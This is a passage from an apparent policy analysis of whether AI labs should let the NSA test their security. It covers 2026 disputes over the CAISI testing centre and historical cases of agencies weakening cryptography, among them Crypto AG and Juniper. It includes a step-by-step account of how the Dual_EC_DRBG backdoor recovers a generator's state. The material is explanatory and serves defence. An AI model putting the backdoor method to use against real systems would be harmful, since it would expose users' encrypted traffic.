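The critics mostly want somebody else to do the testing, or the agencies to do it openly. Schneier would split up the NSA and have what remained put protection ahead of eavesdropping. Hickok wants a robust public evaluation standard and points to CAISI, which already has voluntary agreements with labs. A War on the Rocks commentary proposes a new AI security review agency, created by statute, which a president could not abolish by executive order alone.

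The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, with cleared government agencies still making the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so unlike commercial firms, they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. But they work for the Pentagon and already have ties to the agencies that run the benchmark, so a lab might reasonably wonder whether its secrets would reach the NSA anyway.

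These proposals are about testing models. The nearest equivalent for a lab's own defences would be for private or civilian testers to attempt the break-ins, with the NSA providing only warnings and advice. The NSA would then never hold a map of the lab's network, but the lab would lose the chance to be tested by people who know what foreign spies are doing.

A civilian tester could also come under political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at CAISI, by then renamed to include "Super Intelligence", had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CISA already tests networks, but it is short of staff after recent cuts. CAISI tests models, and getting into a guarded data centre requires different staff, so it would have to learn most of the job from scratch.

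## The case for using them under conditions

A third group accepts both the agencies' skill and the critics' doubts, and wants the agencies to help with testing without being in charge of it. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, took this view of tests on AI models in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026). He thought the US government should use the intelligence agencies' expertise wherever they had it, but he didn't want them to run the whole assessment. AI companies also worry that a model might help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which is not the NSA's field, and no single agency knows enough to judge everything a model can do.

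Uren's reason doesn't apply well to lab security, because the NSA specializes in keeping foreign spies out of networks. The case for letting the agency assess labs only under conditions has to rest on its conflicts of interest instead. The agency would provide the expertise, and somebody else would control the contract, the records and the terms.

Sharing the job between departments isn't enough to achieve this. In May 2026 Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted both the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department to have a role, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). But he wanted the NSA included so that it would have the most capable hacking tools. The NSA has the same interest in getting the models, and giving Commerce a role would do little to limit it.

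### The 2026 dispute over who tests

The Trump administration was split over the same question that month. Commerce officials were resisting a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models, as Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. One of their sources called the dispute a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a third faction, aides who thought any regulation would slow American AI down.

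On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI, its model-testing centre, examine their models before release. Within a week the announcement had been removed. The link led first to an error message and later to the centre's general website, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, which carried a Reuters report. Uren, citing the Washington Post, attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House.

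Executive Order 14409 settled most of the dispute in the NSA's favour in June. It gives the commerce secretary only a consulting role on the testing process and the voluntary framework. That role was a late addition, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compares the signed order with the May draft.

Senator Budd protested against a reported halt to CAISI's publications. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the halt was to apply while the government carried out the order. It was either partial or temporary, since CAISI later posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. By late October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

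In August a commentary in Semafor defended the White House's decision not to publish its testing framework. It argued that the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on what was coming, which could be valuable for offensive hacking and which a government would want to keep private anyway. A lab negotiating with the NSA should assume that some officials see the agency's role the same way.

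### What CAISI does, and whether it tests labs

CAISI has agreements with five developers. Three date from May. The other two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024 and have since been renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover testing before and after a model's release, and joint research.

By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

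The other agencies take part through the TRAINS group, which comes closest to putting the middle view into practice. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, set it up in November 2024 and chairs it. The first members included the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. They lend experts and equipment and run joint red-team exercises, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. This fits Uren's advice well because a civilian body leads and the NSA is one contributor among several. But NIST's announcement sets no limits on what visiting NSA experts may do with what they learn.

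None of this appears to include testing a lab's own security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include evaluating what models can do, looking for backdoors in foreign models and helping to write guidelines on securing AI systems. The list doesn't include breaking into a developer's network, vetting its staff or inspecting its data centres. The centre's research partnerships also concern models. For example, its first benchmark with the company Scale AI has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI is therefore an example of how to organise a test, but a lab can't currently go to it instead of the NSA.

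### Terms a lab could ask for

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 applies only to willing companies, so a lab can set terms before it lets the NSA in. The lab would need to put those terms in its own written agreement, because under the two June directives, the executive order published in the Federal Register and the White House memorandum, no one gains rights enforceable against the government. How far the law would hold an agency to such an agreement is a separate question. The lab also can't copy terms from the voluntary framework for testing models, because the White House has not published it.

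No agreement between an intelligence agency and a lab about testing the lab's defences appears to be public, so most of the conditions below are inferences from the five conflicts of interest. The last column gives the nearest real example where there is one.

| Condition | Conflicts it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tests use dummy files, and no weights leave the site | Wanting the weights | Inference |
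| Lab staff watch the test | Planting a weakness; collecting intelligence on staff or customers | Inference |
| The lab gets the findings when the agency does | Keeping a flaw; favouring or punishing a supplier | Inference; the executive order promises developers model assessments only "as appropriate" |
| The agency discloses every flaw, with no equities review | Keeping a flaw; tolerating a weakness | Inference |
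| Testers stay out of later operations against AI companies | Keeping a flaw; wanting the weights | Inference |
| The agency destroys its data by a set date | Wanting the weights; collecting intelligence on staff or customers | NIST's 2008 testing guide, which recommends deletion rules for outside testers |
| A civilian body holds the contract and records | Collecting intelligence on staff or customers; favouring or punishing a supplier | TRAINS, for model tests |
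| A second team of another kind repeats part of the work | Keeping a flaw; tolerating a weakness; favouring or punishing a supplier | Inference; the Federation of American Scientists proposes outside assessors for model tests |

### Conditions the lab can enforce itself

Testing with a dummy file is probably the easiest condition to agree on. The lab fills a file with random numbers, makes it as large as the real weights and stores it behind the same permissions and alarms. If the testers copy it out, the lab learns that its defences failed without losing anything valuable. The file has to be stored somewhere realistic, because a dummy on a poorly guarded test server reveals little about the safety of the real weights. Any route the testers find to the dummy would also lead to the real weights, so the lab has to close it quickly.

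This condition does not cover weights that the agency gets in another way. Defense One noted that when the NSA's deputy director asked for access to all the models, he could have meant several things, including running a version inside a government environment. A lab that agreed to run one there might already have put a copy of its weights on government machines, however carefully it guarded them during a security test.

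Watching the testers helps most against a planted backdoor or a tester who reads customers' conversations. The lab could require the team to work on lab-owned laptops that record every command. Lab staff could then review the recordings and check that the team had removed its tools.

The biggest drawback of the middle view is that the agency would probably leave its best methods out of the test because they are secret. If the NSA has a classified way of getting through a firewall, it won't want to use it on a machine that the lab is recording. The lab would then get a test much like one a private firm could give it. The lab could relax the recording requirement for part of the test, but it would most want to watch that part.

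Watching the agency's testers also spoils a test of whether the lab's defenders notice an intruder. For that test, the lab would have to tell only two or three people about the attack and let everyone else respond as if it were real.

Getting the findings at the same time as the agency would protect the lab in a dispute with the government. If the agency later gave it a harsh verdict, the lab could point to the notes from each day of the test. The agency would also find it harder to trim the report before handing it over, though the testers would still choose what to write down. The lab should ask for unclassified notes from the start, because some of its engineers may not be allowed to read classified ones.

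### Conditions that depend on the agency's word

A lab could ask the agency to disclose every flaw the test finds and to skip the equities process. The lab could then report each flaw to the product's maker itself. The executive order also created a possible channel by telling the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry to confirm software flaws and help distribute fixes. But the NSA helps set up the clearinghouse, and the order doesn't require the agency to submit the flaws it knows about.

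The promise has a loophole because it covers only flaws that the test finds. Suppose the NSA already has a zero-day in the lab's remote-access software. Its managers could tell the testers to leave that software alone, or send testers who didn't know about the flaw. The agency would technically keep its promise, but the lab would stay exposed. To close the loophole, the agency would have to disclose any flaw it already knew about in the lab's systems. It would very likely refuse, since every lab it tested would then learn about part of its stockpile.

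If testers are barred from later operations, the lab and the agency have to decide which operations the bar covers. If it covers AI companies everywhere, the agency loses some of the people best suited to spying on foreign labs, just after the White House memorandum told the intelligence agencies to give priority to collecting foreign AI technologies. If it covers only American companies, the agency gives up little, but a tester who learned of a flaw at an American lab could still use it against a Chinese one, which would be a reason not to report it. In both cases the testers' colleagues could read the files, so the bar would have to cover the files as well as the people. The lab couldn't check that the agency was following either restriction.

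A sensible deadline for destroying the data is soon after the lab has fixed the problems and somebody has confirmed the fixes. The lab can wipe any notes the testers kept on its machines, but it has to trust the agency to destroy anything they took back to headquarters. Destroying everything would also remove the evidence an investigator would need to find out whether the testers had withheld something. One compromise would be to destroy the network map, the staff files and the instructions for each attack, but keep a list of the systems tested and the number of flaws found in each.

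### A civilian body in the middle

In this arrangement, the NSA's testers would work for a civilian body, which would sign the contract with the lab, store the records and decide who else saw them. The Pentagon could not simply pull the lab's records during a dispute over contract terms. An agency that wanted to use staff-vetting records to recruit informants would first have to ask the civilian body for them.

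The body would need its own experts to tell whether the testers were following the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre under the Commerce Department. The proposal covers AI science and engineering in general, but such a centre could also employ people who know how to attack a network.

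Commerce has interests of its own, however. A lab that gave its records to Commerce would still be giving them to a department that could punish it, as the June restrictions on Anthropic's models showed. CAISI might also be lenient towards American labs in general, because its duties include resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In May the centre took down its own announcement when the White House was unhappy with it, which suggests it might struggle to refuse a request for a lab's file. A legal bar on sharing the records would help more than the centre's good intentions, but the testers would still return to the NSA remembering what they had seen.

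### A second team

The Federation of American Scientists concedes that its plan to add research centres as outside assessors of models would take time and money. It thinks these demands are manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. For lab security, a research centre or private firm could repeat part of the NSA's work without seeing the NSA's report.

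The earlier example with invented figures illustrates how much a second team would help. The assessor that withheld one finding in five left 180 labs with an unreported flaw (100 missed, 80 withheld). If an honest second team found half of these, or 90, the chance that a lab with only clean reports still had a flaw would fall from about 26% after one report to about 15% after two. That is slightly lower than the 17% after a clean report from a single honest expert.

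But the agency would mostly withhold flaws in commercial products, which a second team is less likely to find. If the second team finds half of the missed flaws but only one in ten of the withheld ones, 122 labs keep their flaw, and the chance is about 20%. The agency would still know a way into 72 of those labs.

If a second team tested many labs and kept finding flaws in widely used products that the NSA had not reported, someone who could see all the results might also conclude that the NSA was withholding what it found. Revealing such a pattern would take far more tests than five developers are likely to commission.

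A lab could also hire the private firm first, fix the weak passwords and careless permissions, and bring in the NSA only for what remains. The agency would then learn less about the lab and spend its time on the attacks it understands best. But a larger share of the flaws left for it to find would be ones it might want to keep secret.

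## Would an agency weaken what it vouches for?

A lab that brings in an intelligence agency gets advice as well as test results. The agency may tell the lab which encryption product to buy, how long its keys should be and which repairs can wait. An agency that wanted a way in could recommend something weak and then certify the lab as secure. That would be worse than finding a flaw and keeping quiet, because the agency would have caused the weakness.

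The CIA once owned a company that sold rigged cipher machines to foreign governments, and the NSA promoted a random-number generator that very probably contained a backdoor. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) of the 1970s is a more ambiguous case because the NSA strengthened the cipher in one way and weakened it in another.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company whose machines encrypted governments' diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. Their representatives signed the agreement in Munich, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). Customers still believed they were dealing with an independent firm in a neutral country.

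A cipher machine of this kind generates a stream of characters that should look random and mixes it into the message. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, generates the same stream and removes it. In the rigged models the stream was less random than it looked, and codebreakers who knew its hidden regularities could recover messages much faster than anyone else. The machines still encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, so customers had little reason to complain.

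Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American military governments and the Vatican bought from Crypto AG, though the Soviet Union and China did not. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) reports that the CIA read the messages of allies as well as adversaries for decades. According to a classified internal CIA history cited by Daily Sabah (2020), the machines supplied roughly 40% of the foreign communications that US codebreakers processed in the 1980s. The CIA's historian remarked that foreign governments were paying for "the privilege of having their most secret communications read", and the company made millions of dollars in profit for its two owners.

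The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published the story in February 2020. Two days later the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services opened an inquiry. It found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who was behind Crypto AG, had used that knowledge to decrypt foreign messages itself, and had not told the responsible minister. The committee concluded that the Swiss government shared responsibility for years of exports of "vulnerable" machines, according to SecurityWeek. Swissinfo reports that defence ministry staff had destroyed files on the affair between 2011 and 2014, and that the ministers then in office learned of it only in autumn 2019. In its German-language report (Swiss Parliament, 2021), the committee also criticises the intelligence service for playing down the affair after its director ordered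 a review in 2019.

The CIA's intent with Crypto AG is not in doubt, because the agency wrote its own account of the operation. The case shows that intelligence agencies will sell weak security products for decades, even to friendly governments, and that the secret can last half a century. But the CIA was the vendor, and it wanted to read its customers' messages from the start. The Swiss intelligence service is a closer parallel to an agency that assesses a lab. It had not rigged the machines, but it found out that a company in its own country was exporting weak ones and kept quiet because it could read the messages too. However, the people it left exposed were mostly foreigners, while an American lab would be on the NSA's own side.

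### The Data Encryption Standard

In the mid-1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, turned Lucifer, an IBM cipher, into a public standard called DES, and took advice from the NSA on the design. DES had a much shorter key than Lucifer and different S-boxes, the lookup tables that scramble the data. Nobody explained the new tables, so some cryptographers suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

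The new S-boxes turned out to be better than the old ones. More than a decade later, academics discovered differential cryptanalysis, an attack that encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them and works out the key from the differences in the results. The new S-boxes resisted it. Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security manager, described this history when he served as an outside expert reviewing NIST's work for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report from NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He wrote that against someone who knew the attack, Lucifer with its original S-boxes was weaker than DES's 56-bit key would suggest, even though Lucifer had a 128-bit key.

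The key length is harder to defend. An *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each bit removed halves the work of trying them all. An early proposal gave DES a 64-bit key and the NSA argued for 56 bits, which makes the search 256 times shorter. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about seven months to try every 64-bit key, but only 20 hours to try every 56-bit key. Few organisations besides a large intelligence agency could have considered building such a machine in the 1970s.

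Lipner gave an innocent reason for the shorter key, that it made DES easier to build into the chips of the time. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the same panel, knew of no technical justification. He wrote that a 64-bit version would have run just as fast, and NIST has no written record of how the bureau reached the decision. He thought the shorter key might be an early sign of the NSA's "mixed motives". A third reviewer, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, started from NIST's 2013 judgment that 80 bits were no longer enough. If computers double in power every 18 months, a key 24 bits shorter becomes inadequate 36 years earlier, so 56 bits would have been adequate only until 1977, the year DES came out. NIST did not withdraw support for it until 2004.

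The NSA protected DES against a secret attack that others might discover, but left it open to an expensive one that few besides the NSA could afford. The effect is clear enough, but the motive is an inference. The key length was also public from the start, so users didn't have to trust the NSA about it, and critics immediately objected that it was too short.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

A random-number generator in encryption software stretches a short secret starting value into a long series of numbers that look random. Cryptographers call the series pseudorandom because the same starting value always produces the same numbers. The software sends some of these numbers openly, for instance to label a connection, and uses others as secret keys. The generator's internal state has to stay secret, because anyone who learns it can calculate every number that follows.

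Dual_EC_DRBG gets its numbers from an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can "multiply" by a whole number to reach another point. Going forwards, from *s* and *P* to *sP*, is easy. Going backwards, from *P* and *sP* to *s*, is so hard that much of modern encryption depends on it. The generator uses two fixed, public points, *P* and *Q*. Write x(·) for the first coordinate of a point. From a state s₀, one step runs as follows:

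1. The state updates to s₁ = x(s₀P).
2. The generator calculates r₁ = x(s₁Q), cuts off the top 16 of its 256 bits and releases the other 240.
3. The state updates again, to s₂ = x(s₁P), ready for the next output.

Suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which P = dQ. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out what that person can do with a single output:

1. Try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the true r₁.
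2. Use the equation of the curve to turn each candidate into a full point. For the right candidate this point is R = s₁Q (or its mirror image, which works equally well).
3. Multiply by *d*. Since dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P, the first coordinate of the result is s₂, the generator's next state.
4. Predict the next output from s₂ and throw out the candidates that get it wrong.

An ordinary computer can do this quickly. Anyone without *d* would have to calculate it from *P* and *Q*, which is the hard backwards problem. But whoever chooses *Q* can pick *d* first and then work out a matching *Q*. Deriving *Q* from a public string of text by a published recipe is an easy way to ensure that nobody knows *d*. It therefore matters who chose *Q* and how.

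### How it became a standard

The NSA chose *Q*. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST emailed Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop that summer, to ask where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". He added that it could have come from an open procedure, but the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood at the time why this mattered. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the NSA later told the industry standards group that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

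In 2006 other cryptographers showed that the generator's output was slightly biased. Releasing fewer bits per step would have fixed the bias and also closed the backdoor. The NSA said that no fix was necessary, and NIST accepted this. NIST published the generator that June as one of four in its standard. Users could generate their own points, but NIST advised against it and certified only products that used the NSA's points.

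The international standard came to include Dual_EC_DRBG in much the same way. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted had approved a draft without it. The United States objected to the whole draft and supplied a 153-page replacement that included the generator with the same *P* and *Q*, and the international body adopted the replacement in 2005.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, described the backdoor in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They pointed out that the standard did not say how *Q* was derived, and that a number linking the two points had to exist. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing that number. That November, Schneier (2007) wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone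 had the secret numbers, and left the generator in the standard.

Most cryptographers then forgot about it, assuming that nobody would use something so slow and so suspect. In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents that Snowden had leaked. NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and one called the effort to get the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse". Dozens of commercial products turned out to contain the generator. BSAFE, a package of encryption code that the American firm RSA Security sold to other software makers, used it by default. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed generator.

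### What the evidence shows about intent

Nobody outside the NSA has seen *d* or shown that the agency kept or used it. The argument that the agency built a backdoor on purpose rests on its conduct and on documents describing a programme to influence encryption standards.

The NSA supplied the algorithm and both points, and it blocked a way of choosing *Q* that would have cleared it of suspicion. One of its employees co-wrote a 2008 proposal to make TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, send longer random values in the open, which would have cut the work of the attack from about 2³¹ steps to about 2¹⁵. The stated reason was "cryptographic parity", a phrase that Bernstein and colleagues say cryptographers hardly use and the proposal never defines. A March 2007 revision of the standard repaired the backdoor in cases where an optional feature had disabled it. Project Bullrun's *Modification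 in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) suggests that the NSA asked NIST for this change, but labels the suggestion a theory.

Richard George was technical director of the NSA's defensive side, the Information Assurance Directorate, until 2011. He gave a different account in a 2014 talk, saying that the agency wanted to use the generator itself and had told NIST that nobody else would choose something so ugly and slow. This may well be true, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, because an agency that alone held *d* could safely protect its own systems with the generator while reading other people's traffic. George also said that he had challenged critics to put in their own points and carry out the attack in real life, and that no one had. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others had posted a paper doing that the month before his talk. On a small computing cluster, they recovered the generator's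 state in under three seconds for one version of BSAFE, about an hour for another, and one to three hours for Microsoft's library.

Michael Wertheimer, a former research director of the NSA, called its failure to drop support for the generator "regrettable" in an article for mathematicians. Matthew Green pointed out in Cryptography Engineering (2015) that Wertheimer regretted only the continued support, not the generator's inclusion in the standard. A group of cryptographers replied in the Notices of the AMS (2015) that he "never issues a direct denial". Wertheimer was not formally speaking for the agency. An NSA spokesperson said he had retired before he submitted the article, according to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*.

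NIST's outside reviewers differed in how strongly they blamed the NSA and NIST. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor and that NIST had acted in good faith. Lipner saw no clear signs in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm, though he listed many process failures. Preneel called NIST negligent and said he had too little information to decide whether it was complicit. Felten's view of the NSA's role is the most convincing. If the NSA had no backdoor to hide, it could have published how it chose *Q*, but it has not done so in more than twenty years.

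### The Juniper case

Someone other than a backdoor's designer may also use it. Juniper Networks, an American company, sold firewalls and virtual private network (VPN) devices, which encrypt traffic between an organisation's sites. Its customers included federal agencies. In 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, using its own value of *Q*. Juniper said in 2013 that this was safe because a second generator processed the output before anything used it.

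Checkoway et al. (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of ScreenOS and found that the second generator never ran. A loop counter always had the wrong value when the program reached that step, so the program skipped it and sent raw output from Dual_EC_DRBG onto the network. The same 2008 release also lengthened the random values that the devices sent unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32, and an attacker needs at least 26 bytes of raw output to exploit the generator.

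Then, in 2012, someone broke into Juniper's source code and replaced its *Q* with a different one. The intruder changed little else besides the expected answer in a self-test. Anyone who had the number for the original *Q* lost the ability to decrypt traffic, and the intruder presumably gained it. Juniper shipped the altered software for about three years before announcing the discovery in December 2015. To check that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed a *Q* for which they knew *d*, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each one using only the traffic recorded from that connection.

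This doesn't show that the NSA had a way into Juniper's devices. Juniper has never explained how it generated its original point, *Q*, and the researchers could not tell who replaced it. They could show that a generator designed in a way that allows a backdoor is an easy target for an intruder who can change its code. Without that design to build on, the intruder would have had to make much larger changes and run a greater risk of discovery. Juniper's first repair restored its original *Q*, and the company agreed to remove the generator only after the press had covered the research.

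### NIST's response

Within days of the September 2013 reports, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG. In April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the public's loss of confidence, but it did not say that there was a backdoor (NIST, 2014). It published the final version without the generator in June 2015.

When the points came under suspicion, NIST asked itself whether it thought there was a trapdoor. Its staff told the outside reviewers that this was the wrong question, and that the possibility of a trapdoor should have been enough to make NIST doubt whether the generator belonged in a standard. They had trusted the NSA partly because NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. In his notes on an early draft of the industry standard, Kelsey asked "one of the NSA guys" with the right background to check a passage, because he had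 reached the limit of his competence. The Visiting Committee recommended that NIST hire more experts and be able to reject the NSA's advice.

NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented publication. It also put another $6 million into cryptographic and related work, and began to review its agreement with the NSA. It finished revising its procedures in March 2016. Federal law required NIST to consult the NSA throughout. A lab has more freedom, but it would depend just as much on the NSA's judgment if nobody on its staff could check the advice.

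### How far the analogy holds

The CIA's customers at Crypto AG were the governments it wanted to spy on. The NSA, by contrast, wants to keep American labs safe from China, and a badly guarded server is open to Chinese spies as well as to the NSA. Weakening one lab's controls would also gain the agency less than weakening an international standard, which can open thousands of foreign networks. If the agency wants the lab's models, it can usually ask for them, and it may have legal means to compel access, which would make secretly weakening the lab's security unnecessary.

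Dual_EC_DRBG makes this less reassuring, because it was an American standard. NIST certified more than 50 products that contained it, and American companies and federal agencies relied on some of them. If the NSA kept *d*, it accepted weaker protection for Americans in exchange for reading foreigners' traffic. It would have assumed that nobody else could use the weakness, an idea people at the agency call "NOBUS", for "nobody but us". Felten wrote that the suspected backdoors in NIST's standards did not meet this test, since each would have made users less safe against criminals and other spies too. An agency may sincerely want a lab protected from China and still favour a weakness that it believes only it can use.

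General advice is less of a worry than advice on particular products. If an agency told a lab to postpone vetting its staff or to leave the weights on an ordinary server, the advice would help every foreign service equally, and most security engineers would object. The agency is more likely to be tempted to recommend something with a secret weakness it can exploit, such as an encryption device whose traffic it can already read, a particular supplier of secure chips, or a set of cryptographic constants that it generated in a way it won't discuss. Any of these would resist an ordinary thief and might resist the Chinese government for a while, so the agency's testers could truthfully report that the lab was much safer than before.

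If the recommended product had such a weakness and the lab used it to protect customers' conversations, the agency could also read what foreign companies and governments ask the lab's models. That would bring the lab closer to Crypto AG's position, because the agency's targets would be the lab's customers.

The officials who pass on an agency's advice may not know whether the agency has weakened it. George worked on the NSA's defensive side, and by his own account he asked NIST to include the generator. If there was a backdoor, either he knew about it or his colleagues let him vouch for something they had rigged. A lab that deals only with the agency's defenders could find them honest and still receive weakened advice.

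### Could a lab tell?

The past cases came to light at very different speeds, depending mostly on what outsiders could examine.

| Case | What outsiders could examine | How long it took to come out |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | The machines, but not who owned the company | About 50 years |
| DES's short key | The key length | Public from the start |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | The whole algorithm, but not how the NSA chose *Q* | About a year to a public warning, seven to the leaked documents |
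| Juniper's altered *Q* | Compiled software, but not the source code | About three years |

Testing the finished product would not have helped much. Checkoway and colleagues found that nobody could distinguish the altered Juniper software's output from that of earlier versions without knowing *d*. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS without noticing that its second generator never ran, and several experienced researchers missed the faulty loop even though they knew there was probably a bug nearby. Certification also missed a simpler fault. Bernstein and colleagues describe a certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that failed its own self-test whenever a user turned Dual_EC_DRBG on.

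Publication alone is not enough either, because someone has to read what is published. Two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom understood the backdoor by January 2005 and applied for a patent that covered both using it and avoiding it. The application appeared online in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard, but went generally unnoticed until December 2013. A lab's security plan would get even less scrutiny, since the lab would have good reason not to publish it.

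But a lab can protect itself without proving that anyone meant harm. For every recommendation, it can ask whether the agency *could* have a secret way in, as NIST belatedly did. If so, the lab can often remove the possibility easily. It can generate its own constants by a public method, create its own keys on its own hardware, or put two products from unrelated suppliers in series so that a secret way into one isn't enough. NIST could have replaced the NSA's *Q* in 2005 with very little effort. An agency with no hidden interest should not mind such changes, so a strong objection to one, or an order not to discuss it, would be a warning sign.

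The lab can also copy NIST's later reforms by recording who recommended each control and why. It can then show the non-secret parts of that record to outside cryptographers, who saw the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST did. If the agency says its reasons for recommending a control are classified, the lab should choose a different one wherever it can.

Advice that the agency omits is harder to examine. A lab can compare the agency's recommendations with a public list, such as RAND's benchmarks for each security level, and ask about anything missing. This comparison would probably reveal a weakness like DES's short key, which anyone could measure, but it would not reveal a rigged device like Crypto AG's, because the list would include an encryption device and the lab would have one.

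## Would an agency keep the flaws it finds?

An agency can also leave a lab exposed by finding a flaw and keeping it secret. US officials decide whether to keep such flaws secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose written rules favour disclosure. The few published figures suggest the government withholds only a small share of the flaws it puts through the process. But the rules cover flaws in products, and a lab assessment would find many weaknesses of other kinds.

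### How the US process works

The government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and kept its existence secret until 2014. That April, researchers announced Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, and Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied this and revealed the process to support its denial. Until then the process had hardly functioned. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that the NSA had reviewed its discoveries internally, without bringing them to the National Security Council.

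Under the current charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the default is to tell the maker of the flawed product. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to show a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Defense Department's seat covers Cyber Command and both the codebreakers and the defenders at the NSA. An official at the National Security Council directs the process. The NSA runs the secretariat, so NSA testers who found a flaw at a lab would submit it to their own agency.

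A flaw qualifies for review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known, and it counts as publicly known once the vendor knows about it. The review then runs as follows:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to the secretariat, names the affected products and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day.
3. Members with a stake in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
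4. If someone objects, the agencies' experts have seven business days to look for a compromise.
5. If they find none, the board votes. It normally meets once a month.
6. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.
7. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the vendor, where possible within seven business days.

If every step takes its full time, the vendor could wait about eight weeks, even without an appeal. Once a year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept. If the government learns before then that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting one, the board's members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

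The charter also lists questions for the board to weigh. On the defensive side, these include how widely people use the product, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch. On the intelligence side, they include how useful the flaw is against important targets, whether the agencies have another way to get the same intelligence, and whether disclosure would expose their sources or methods. The list also covers what would happen to the government's relations with industry and foreign partners if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

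That question about industry should help a lab, since companies would be angry to learn that the government had kept a flaw it found while testing one of them. But the board's list has no question about how an agency found the flaw, so a zero-day that the NSA found while testing a lab at its invitation goes through the same review as one it took from a Russian hacker.

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that the board has no reliable formula for combining the answers. Even Microsoft struggles to estimate the risk from many of its own flaws, because it can't see every medical device or banking machine that contains its code.

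### What the numbers show

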